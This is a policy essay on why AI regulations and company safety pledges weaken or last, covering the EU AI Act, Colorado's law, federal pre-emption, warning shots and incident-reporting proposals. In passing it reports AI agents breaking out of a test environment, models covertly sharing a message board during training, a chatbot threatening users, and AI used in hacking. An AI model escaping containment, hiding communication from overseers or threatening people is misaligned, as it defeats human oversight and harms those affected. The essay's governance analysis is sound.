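The companies' own promises were weaker from the start, because no official could penalise a company for breaking them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised at the White House to test their models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks. Another nine had joined by the following summer.

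The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes how companies that called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 changed course as the political mood shifted. By its account, Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was essential, then lobbied against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. The contrast is a little unfair, because the later lobbying was against SB 1047, which could have made OpenAI liable for harm and so was not minor for the company. A company can also favour a federal licence and oppose a state liability law without contradicting itself. Still, the episode shows that a general statement of support for regulation commits a company to little.

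Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023, when it adopted a policy of pausing training or release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace. The pledge had lasted about 29 months, but for most of that time it was easy to keep because Anthropic's models were well short of the most dangerous levels the policy described. A promise to pause becomes hard to keep only when the danger is close, which is also when the public most needs the company to keep it.

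Anthropic remained cautious in some ways after dropping its pledge. Within ten weeks, it withheld Mythos from the public without being required to, though safety may not have been its only reason. In November, The Next Web reported that a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the dropped pledge as a reason to call Anthropic unsafe. Breaking a voluntary promise can therefore draw criticism, but this criticism came nine months later and carried no penalty.

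Under California's SB 53, a company can weaken its published safety framework if it publicly explains the change, so the law mainly protects the public from companies weakening their frameworks in secret.

### What the EU delayed and what it kept

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages. Bans on a few uses of AI applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce the developers' duties began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to start on the same day.

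In June 2026 the EU approved amendments that postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. Industry had also pressed for a delay, and the Commission had already withdrawn a planned directive on AI liability in 2025.

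In 2025 the AI Now Institute expected European officials to loosen the rules through implementation and leave the text alone, because it thought they would be embarrassed to be seen bending to American pressure. Instead, legislators changed the text openly, and they used the same package to ban nudify apps. Legislators who reopen a law can tighten some parts and loosen others, depending on who is paying attention to which part.

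The rules for general-purpose models probably survived because they apply to a few companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules would have affected thousands of European employers, manufacturers and public bodies. Nearly all the large model developers had also agreed in 2025 to follow a voluntary code of practice for complying with the general-purpose rules, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. By then they had spent money on compliance and had less to gain from delay. Patashnik's theory roughly predicts this, but the alarm over Mythos, a few weeks before negotiators settled the package, would have made the general-purpose rules awkward to weaken anyway.

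It is harder to tell how much the Act has changed companies' conduct. Before August 2026 the Commission could only ask for access to a model. It reached an agreement with Anthropic about Mythos on 1 June, after several meetings. CNBC's sources, as cited by PPC Land, said that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed the American government's permission to share the model, and that American officials generally opposed sharing it abroad. The Commission now has formal powers but has barely started to use them, and an American ban on sharing a model could still obstruct it.

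### Colorado's law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The law required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Those companies also had to run risk management programmes and assess each system's likely effects.

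When Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Colorado AI Act, he said that it created a "complex compliance regime" and that legislators should amend it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). He then set up a working group to propose changes. Attempts to amend the law failed in the regular 2025 session, and he called a special session partly to try again. The law's starting date moved from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm.

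In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law violated the rights to free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and the court put this into an order that also covered any law replacing it that session. On 14 May, 47 days before the law was due to take effect, Polis signed a replacement that had passed both chambers by overwhelming majorities. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the 2024 law as "never implemented".

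| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to avoid discrimination | Reasonable care | Dropped, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management and impact assessments | Required of companies using the systems | Dropped |
| Reports to the attorney general | Required | Dropped |
| Notice to the people affected | Required | Required before use and within 30 days of an adverse decision |
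| Correction of data and human review | Appeal after an adverse decision | Kept, with review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Private lawsuits under the law | No | No |

If an automated system turns someone down for a job, the replacement law still lets them ask why, correct wrong data and have a human review the decision. But *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, points out that many of the industries most likely to use such systems are exempt. Individual rights are also a poor substitute for testing. One rejected applicant can't tell whether a system turns down women or older people more often, because that pattern shows up only across many decisions.

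The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and companies have already asked for more time. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. His office also said in October that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied that such a statement would not bind later decisions and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported similar objections from technology and banking groups. The enforcement statement could have much the same effect as another delay, without a vote by the legislature.

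Patashnik's theory fits this history well. Companies faced the cost of preparing from the day Polis signed the 2024 law, so they had a reason to fight it at once. The law's beneficiaries were people whom an algorithm would treat fairly in 2026 or later, and none of them could know who they were. A long delay before a law takes effect makes it easier to pass, but in this case it also gave opponents two years to fight the law before anyone had benefits to defend.

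### Who may regulate: the fight over state laws

A state law can also lose its force without the state repealing it, because a federal law can override state laws on the same subject (pre-emption). In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Forty state attorneys general opposed it, including Colorado's, although EPIC notes that Governor Polis supported it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* takes the vote as clear evidence that the Senate did not want a blanket override.

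The 99 votes to remove the moratorium overstate how many senators opposed the idea. Ted Cruz, its chief supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, fell apart. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, senators had little reason to support it publicly. The result shows only that its supporters lacked a majority.

Congress then left a moratorium out of its annual defence bill, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Legal pressure can work without a ruling. In Colorado, the federal government backed xAI's suit against the state's AI law, and the legislature replaced the law before any judge had decided whether it was constitutional. But Polis had wanted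 changes since 2024, so legislators might well have acted without the lawsuit.

Roll Call reported that the June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would override state laws for three years. Its main duties for frontier developers would also expire after three years, according to DLA Piper. An expiry date can make legislators check whether a rule works. It also sets a date for reopening the debate, and on Coffee's account the industry would be better prepared for it than the public. The summary of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives no end date for either the override or the duties.

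Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the bill's override of state laws and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws, creating what she called a federal floor. Companies would then lose the main thing they wanted from a federal law, a single set of rules. Ted Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further, and Broadband Breakfast reported that he is drafting his own bill.

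Whether a federal law sets a floor or a ceiling matters most for durability when federal enforcement weakens. If a president stopped enforcing a federal ceiling, nothing would replace it, whereas under a floor California or New York could still enforce a stricter law. Congress has passed neither version. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

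### Party politics

Rules that only one party supports are likely to be reversed when the other takes power, as Biden's order was. *How new issues become polarized* identifies four things that can turn a new subject into a party dispute: how people define the problem, which instrument they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy field they attach it to. A bill's sponsors have some choice over the policy field, which the study calls "subsystem shopping". An algorithm that sets insurance prices can go to the insurance committee as a question of fair pricing, while an algorithm that predicts crime raises the dispute over race and policing. The study argues that early sponsors often chose quiet fields, and that agreement became harder as AI became tied to existing disputes, lobbying became better organised and bills moved from studies to binding rules.

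Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data outlasted the state's 2024 AI law, which was replaced in 2026. The replacement generally treats insurers who comply with the 2021 law as complying with the new one too. The 2024 law covered many industries and defined the problem as discrimination, on which the parties already disagreed, and the Trump administration made it a prime target. But the insurance law also had an existing, experienced regulator and fewer companies to satisfy, and either could explain why it survived.

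The study is better evidence of the early agreement than of the later division. Its survey went to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and only 129 offices answered. The case studies cover laws that passed between 2019 and 2022, so they leave out bills that failed because the parties disagreed. For the period after ChatGPT's release, the study relies mainly on other researchers' opinion polls and on federal events.

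So far, disputes over how long AI rules should last have arisen within the parties as well as between them, with some members worried about growth and others about harm. In Colorado in 2026, Democrats controlled both chambers of the legislature that replaced the state's AI law, and a Democratic governor signed the replacement. Party division also does not explain the Senate vote of 2025 or the two parties' joint sponsorship of the FRONTIER Act. These disputes could become more partisan if one party makes AI safety its issue in 2028, as Democrats did with climate change.

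### Do statutes, staff or money make a rule last?

The table lists the main rules and promises that came out of the attention to AI in 2023 and the months after, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule or promise | Form | Age or lifespan | Present status | Main cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises at the White House | Voluntary | 3 years 4 months | No means of enforcement | Companies' interests shifted |
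| Anthropic's pause pledge | Voluntary | 29 months | Dropped | Competition |
| Biden's order | Executive order | Under 15 months | Revoked | New president |
| AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Staffed body without powers to compel | 3 years | Still testing models | New president, who renamed it |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Statute with a staffed enforcer | 2 years 4 months | In force, with enforcement powers since August | Little change |
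| EU duties for high-risk uses | Statute | 2 years 4 months | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Late standards, industry pressure |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Statute | 2 years | Replaced before it took effect | Governor's doubts, industry pressure, lawsuit |

The texts of statutes have lasted longer than the executive order, as one would expect, because a president can revoke an order alone, while repealing a statute takes a majority and usually some public argument. But the order bound companies within months, and Colorado's law never bound anyone. How early a rule takes effect may influence conduct as much as its legal form does.

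Rules with staff to carry them out have lasted better than duties without staff. CAISI outlived the administration that created it, and the EU kept to its timetable for the part of the AI Act that the Commission's own AI Office enforces. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the June draft by Trahan and Obernolte would have written existing federal AI programmes into law, which would protect them from the next president's orders. No one proposed writing Biden's reporting duty into law.

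However, CAISI may have lasted simply because it places little burden on companies and gives them a respected test result. The AI Now Institute complains that Anthropic and the data company Scale AI helped to develop the American and British institutes' methods, which it regards as letting the industry lead its own regulation. On Patashnik's theory, this involvement also gives companies a reason to defend the institutes. If so, these bodies survive because they don't compel anyone, and we can't infer from their survival whether a body with the power to compel companies would last.

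Money and staff do not guarantee that rules last either. The Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and funded it through the Federal Reserve so that Congress could not squeeze its budget each year. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff, and Congress cut its funding limit by almost half. Staff losses have affected AI policy too. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by PPC Land, suggests that the Treasury leads much of the work under the June 2026 order partly because other agencies had lost so many cybersecurity workers.

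No group of ordinary people yet depends on any rule in the table. Airline passengers notice fares and pensioners notice a smaller cheque, but hardly anyone would notice if a developer stopped sending test results to the government. Companies that sell audits may be the first group with a stake. Illinois's auditors, and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers if it passes, would earn their living from these laws, so they would have good reason to lobby to keep them, though not necessarily to keep them strict.

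### Three years is a short time

Attention to AI has not faded, so nobody knows yet how these rules will fare when it does. Colorado replaced its law five weeks after the Mythos announcement, and EU negotiators agreed to delay the high-risk rules in the same month. Alarm about AI was rising at the time, but it was about hacking, and the weakened rules dealt mostly with unfair decisions about jobs, loans and benefits. Public attention to one danger does not protect rules about another, and it may take up time that legislators would have spent defending those rules.

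The ages in the table are also weak evidence of how long the surviving rules will last. If a fragile rule had a 20 per cent chance of repeal each year and a sturdy one had a 5 per cent chance, 51 per cent of fragile rules and 86 per cent of sturdy ones would still exist after three years. A sturdy rule would be less than twice as likely as a fragile one to last that long, so three years of survival is weak evidence that a rule is sturdy. After eight years the figures would be 17 and 66 per cent, making survival stronger evidence. Congress took almost eight years to loosen Dodd-Frank's threshold for banks, and Silicon Valley Bank failed almost five years after that.

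Enforcement is even more recent. No company is publicly known to have paid a fine under any rule in the table, and the Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models for only four months.

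## Should governments wait for an event, and what can they prepare beforehand?

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many people and companies depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Fear of blame pushes officials to act late. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously think acting late is also wiser, at least for strict rules.

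### The case for waiting

Campaigners who warn early can lose trust they will need later. Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that people worried about advanced AI used the attention that followed ChatGPT to push for rules on systems that did not exist yet. To persuade busy officials, they needed vivid scenarios, such as AI helping someone make a pathogen. They lost credibility when evidence suggested that the models of the day posed little biological danger. Companies also had a reason to organise against the proposals, because the costs would be immediate. Many critics of California's SB 1047 still opposed it after its supporters made real concessions.

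A rule for a future technology can also miss its target. Winter and Bullock (2026) give two examples in *Radical Optionality*. Congress wrote the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 with digital tape recorders in mind, but people were soon copying music on personal computers, which the Act did not cover. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1.

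Later events support Leicht only in part. The defeat of SB 1047 did not prevent California from passing a milder law a year later. The EU's early duties for general-purpose models gave the European Commission powers it could use after AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Leicht expected medium-sized harms to arrive before the worst ones and to raise awareness without much help from campaigners. Those harms arrived, but Congress still passed nothing. He acknowledged that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly.

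### The case for acting early

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that companies facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all used calls for more evidence to delay it. The paper puts two older statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and invites readers to guess which is about AI. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action.

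All four of these dangers turned out to be real, but companies also ask for more evidence when an alarm is mistaken, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems. In the 1970s, by contrast, biologists worried that splicing genes might create new diseases, and the US National Institutes of Health imposed strict guidelines in 1976. Experiments showed that the danger was smaller than feared and the guidelines were too strict, but the agency was able to correct them and began to relax them within a few years.

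Casper and colleagues make the better argument that officials lack evidence partly because no rule requires companies to produce it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have legal reasons not to write down the dangers they notice, since a plaintiff's lawyer may later read the document to a jury.

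They therefore distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Uncertainty can justify postponing the ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner. They list 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of these fully in place and the United States had one, its AI Safety Institute. If companies had been required to register even unreleased models, officials would have known that the one in the Hugging Face breach existed.

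The two sides have moved closer. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Li Fei-Fei, which called for strong evidence before governments commit to far-reaching rules. They also complain that five of the 17 did not disclose ties to companies. A year later, Li helped to lead Newsom's panel and Bommasani was a lead writer of its report. All the information-producing measures the report recommended are on Casper's list. The two sides still disagree about when to adopt rules that would stop a company from doing something.

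The argument for acting early is strongest where a mistake can't be undone. A long run of safe results can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Even if each flight had carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster, there would have been a 39 per cent chance of nine safe flights.

An example with invented numbers shows why the cost of a rule matters. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and that a rule adopted in time would prevent a quarter of such catastrophes. Adopting it now is worth $5 billion on average, before counting its cost. Suppose also that a timely warning precedes half of all catastrophes, and that the chance of a warning, including false alarms, is 10 per cent. A government that waits pays for the rule only if a warning comes, but gets only half the protection.

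| Cost of the rule | Net benefit of acting now | Net benefit of waiting for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.45 billion |
| $5 billion | $0 | $2 billion |

With these numbers, the government should adopt the cheap rule now and wait for a warning before adopting the expensive one. If warnings never came in time, waiting would prevent nothing and would still cost money after every false alarm. The case for waiting therefore depends on the belief that warnings will come in time, which people in the AI safety movement have debated for years.

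### Would a warning shot persuade anyone?

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe have hoped that a smaller disaster would come first, frighten the public and bring the rules they had long asked for. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report from the British institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make this argument carefully for international rules. They don't want a crisis, but they think the United States and China are unlikely to cooperate until the consequences of doing nothing become too serious. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to a new international board to watch over banks and to stricter capital requirements. The Covid-19 pandemic killed millions of people but led to much weaker international rules. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to disputes about the virus's origin, distrust of experts, weak institutions and governments' readiness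 to blame one another.

On this account, a clear culprit can hinder a treaty, although having one helped the American oil law pass. This may be because a government accused of causing a disaster takes part in the treaty negotiations, whereas Exxon had no vote in Congress.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development reply that people cannot tell what a disaster means from the event alone. If an AI system in charge of intensive-care equipment let patients die, the first reports might blame a power cut and later ones a faulty update. Many people would settle on an explanation before investigators found the cause. On this view, an event persuades only people who already know what it would mean, so campaigners have to explain this beforehand.

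*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists incidents before the Hugging Face breach that officials mostly ignored. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several intrusions. That winter someone used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. The Hugging Face breach did far less damage but drew more attention. The essay attributes this partly to OpenAI itself announcing that the breach mattered. Most of the details of the Mexican attack came from little-known security firms. People who had followed the subject needed less persuading. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, described the breach as exposing a blind spot in AI policy.

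The response to Mythos is a partial exception, because the Trump administration had shown little sympathy for warnings about AI. But finance officials already knew what a successful attack on a bank would mean, so they could understand this warning without a theory of AI risk.

In the 2024 essay *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern makes a more basic objection, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible has happened yet, one person can see a narrow escape where another sees a minor bug that engineers have fixed. Anyone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot is therefore promising only to believe in the risk once they are convinced of it. People also get used to harmless failures, as they often do before a major industrial accident.

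Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, describes three very different interpretations of the Hugging Face breach. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face marvelled at what the models had done by themselves. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, saw proof that governments should ban its development. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick largely agrees with Guido. She argues that OpenAI was simply careless, and that talk of unstoppable machines advertises its product and steers legislators towards kill switches. She would require incident reports, independent audits of test environments, security standards and liability for harm to outsiders.

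Someone who thinks the models were dangerous and someone who thinks the engineers were careless could both support Klonick's list. Legislators can often agree on a remedy without agreeing on what an event meant, so Gwern's objection is less damaging than it first appears. Gwern's point about familiarity has more support. Altman visited Congress soon after OpenAI's admission, and a reporter who asked whether the breach had come up noted the answer as "not really", according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. However, 15 Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August demanding that it preserve all its records of the incident.

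Other pessimists fear that a shock would make policy worse by making people more afraid without helping them understand the problem better. A frightened government might punish the most careful companies, or conclude that AI is so powerful that it must be the first to build it. DeepSeek's R1 had something like this effect in 2025, when American politicians took it mainly as a reason to race. The export controls of 12 June 2026 are a better example, since they hit a company that had held back its most dangerous model. The government soon lifted them, but backing down would be much harder after an event that killed people.

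By 2026 some people in the movement had concluded that they did not need a disaster. An AI system that could kill everyone would threaten politicians too, so politicians may act once they understand the danger. A small incident or a determined campaign could be enough to get their attention. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter was one such campaign, and it called for preparing to slow the most advanced AI work if necessary. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Mowshowitz, describes how the breach changed the debate about the letter. People learned that OpenAI's models had for months shared what amounted to a message board during training, and that the company had noticed only after the attack.

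The results support this view for modest rules. Illinois legislators passed their audit law before anyone knew of the breach, and California had already passed its disclosure law without a catastrophe. Campaigns and incidents together had not led to strict federal rules by December.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the legal research institute LawAI, propose a way to avoid choosing between acting early and acting late. They want governments to hold off on strict rules for now while building the ability to write good ones quickly. They call this *radical optionality*. It is "optionality" because it keeps choices open, and "radical" because governments would put almost unlimited money, effort and political capital into building that ability.

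Winter and Bullock assume that AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did might arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that governments will have to oversee any technology with such military uses, and will need years to build the capacity to do it well. With so much at stake, they think a programme with only a 5 per cent chance of helping would be worth paying for. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had already taken a similar middle position, warning against both policies built on speculative fears and a regulatory vacuum.

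Most of their measures would give governments more information. They would have companies report test results to a federal office, protect whistleblowers even when nobody has broken a law, and let an agency update the definition of a frontier model. They calculate that the reporting rule proposed by President Biden's Commerce Department would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They also support funding better security at AI companies, and they oppose overriding state laws before there is a federal rule to replace them.

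The proposal would counter several weaknesses of blame-driven rules. A definition that an agency can revise is less likely to fit only the last event, and officials who already receive reports will not have to rely on a company's announcement. But the proposal underestimates the political difficulty. It treats its cost as mostly taxpayers' money, but it asks politicians to spend heavily on preparedness, which won no votes in Healy and Malhotra's study.

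In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) admits that he can't promise officials won't abuse new powers. One reader of the article observed that the harder problem is deciding when to use an option. A government that has kept its options open can still do nothing, for the same reasons as before.

### Bills drafted in advance

Laws passed after a crisis have often been drafted before it, so one way to prepare is to draft better ones. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on lawmaking in crises, gives three American examples. The bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a plan that Treasury officials had drafted months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before a huge Russian hacking operation was discovered. The PATRIOT Act, passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, included surveillance powers that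 officials had long wanted.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose doing the same with treaties. Negotiators would settle the structure and main duties beforehand, in separable parts, so governments could choose the parts that suit the crisis. American officials had prepared an amendment to the ozone treaty, covering a further group of refrigerant gases, years before governments adopted it in 2016.

A bill prepared in advance can still be bad or written for a different problem. Drafters can reduce that risk by checking the text against past incidents and invented ones, including an accident at a company that the bill's definitions leave out. Anyone who had checked the AI Kill Switch Act against a few containment failures would have noticed its exclusion for testing. These checks take a few days, which drafters are unlikely to have in the week after a disaster.

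### Reporting and investigating incidents

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about their altitude. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed in the same place for the same reason, and United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. The US government then set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. NASA runs it because pilots would hesitate to report their mistakes to the agency that licenses them, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

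AI has no system like this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that most legal definitions, including the EU's definition of a serious incident, cover actual harm but not near misses. It also cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents. An official who relied on companies' monitoring software would miss many incidents. Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, has also proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act that would go further than the state laws. According to PYMNTS, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about incidents such as a model trying to evade human oversight. The department would have to inform Congress of the most serious cases within 48 hours.

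Near-miss reporting would make it harder for an official to claim ignorance after a disaster. A confidential system would also reduce the penalty for honesty that OpenAI and Anthropic faced in 2026, when they were subpoenaed after making disclosures. But protecting companies that report could let a careless developer escape punishment by confessing quickly. The aviation system deals with this by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations from protection.

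Someone must also investigate what happened after an incident. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, say that as far as they know, the only people who examined the Hugging Face breach did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. At an event in August, LawAI also called for compulsory reporting and the ability to investigate serious incidents before the next one occurs.

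The NTSB can't fine anyone or write safety rules. It establishes a probable cause and makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation has 90 days to answer the important ones. Courts may not admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. These limits make it easier for airlines and pilots to cooperate. They also separate finding out what went wrong from deciding whom to punish, which blame-driven politics tends to merge. An AI investigator could have told Congress whether the models or OpenAI's engineers were more at fault, though probably not in the two days before the first bills appeared. It might also come to depend on the companies for its experts, since few people elsewhere understand frontier models.

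### Powers with defined triggers

An if-then rule states what must happen when a given condition is met. AI companies' own safety policies work this way, with tests for dangerous abilities and stronger safeguards planned for each level of danger. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests building such policies into China's emergency planning, which has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. Chinese authorities were extending this system to advanced AI but had not yet worked out the mechanisms for prevention and warning. Anthropic's pledge to pause was also an if-then rule, but the company could drop it because nobody else controlled when it took effect.

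Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to hold contingency powers that take effect automatically when predefined conditions are met. These powers might include demanding data and temporarily restricting an AI system, subject to scrutiny by the courts and the public. Such a trigger could help officials avoid blame, as the automatic rise in Social Security payments did, because an official who restricts a popular product can say that the law required it. An official who ignores the trigger, however, must explain why.

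Triggers will often go off by mistake if the danger is rare. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. It would flag 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so 84 per cent of the alarms would be false. A government that shut down every flagged model would soon lose support for the rule. If the alarm instead led to a second test, equally accurate and with independent errors, about 62 per cent of the models that failed both would be dangerous. A good trigger should therefore lead first to a less disruptive step, such as a closer examination, and to shutdown only in confirmed cases.

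LawAI has proposed an unusual kind of trigger, called an *automatability trigger*. Congress would pass a strict rule now, but it would take effect only once AI could do most of the work of complying with it. In LawAI's sample text, a rule on exporting dangerous models would start a month after the Commerce Secretary found a system that could tell which models the rule covered, with an error rate of no more than 1 per cent and at a cost of no more than $10,000 per model. Supporters of regulation would accept a delay in exchange for opponents' commitment to accept the rule later. LawAI concedes that a Secretary who disliked the rule could block it by never making the finding. The trigger therefore depends on the Secretary unless the law says what happens if the Secretary does nothing.

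Winter and Bullock deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their list. They wrote in April, when the Pentagon was already using powers meant for foreign adversaries against Anthropic. They observed that a government might need the same measures in a real emergency, and they saw no complete solution. But officials still have such powers even if a proposal leaves them out. Less than eight weeks after they wrote, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

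This is a reason to write a narrow power into law rather than hope that officials will have none. The limits in the FRONTIER Act's emergency section would have exposed the June decision to more scrutiny. But a president who wanted to punish a company could still claim an imminent catastrophe, and judges are often reluctant to question such claims. Requiring an independent technical body to confirm the danger within days would help, if the president could not dismiss its members.

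### People who know what to do

That condition is becoming harder to meet. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed out that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If a president can replace an expert body's members this way, they may reach whatever findings the president wants.

Expertise is still worth having. Winter and Bullock note that Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and they suggest a reserve of private-sector specialists whom the government could call on in an emergency. Officials also need practice. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In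 the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. Such an exercise lets officials find out which ministry is in charge before a real emergency. American agencies spent the spring of 2026 disputing who should test AI models, and they might have benefited from one.

Leicht thought campaigners should have used the attention AI got in 2023 mainly to build and protect the new safety institutes. Few people oppose an institute that can't compel anyone, and its advice will be influential at the next opportunity to regulate. But the institutes came out of the alarm that followed ChatGPT, so even this preparation needed an event.

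### Review dates and sunset clauses

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Sixteen of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions were to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. Fear of blame discourages legislators from letting a security power lapse, because they will look reckless if an attack follows.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency had used one of the provisions that were still temporary to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Because that provision was due to expire in June 2015, its supporters needed a vote to keep it, and Congress ended the bulk collection that month. The remaining temporary provisions lapsed in March 2020, when Congress and the president could not agree on renewing them. Although the sunset clause did not remove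 the powers by itself, it gave critics an opportunity to challenge them once the public had a reason to care.

Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, so powers over AI should end unless legislators vote to renew them. Companies' duties tend to weaken instead, and if they expired the same way, companies could escape them by preventing a vote. Duties should therefore continue unless legislators vote to change them, with a published review every two or three years to remove the ones that don't work.
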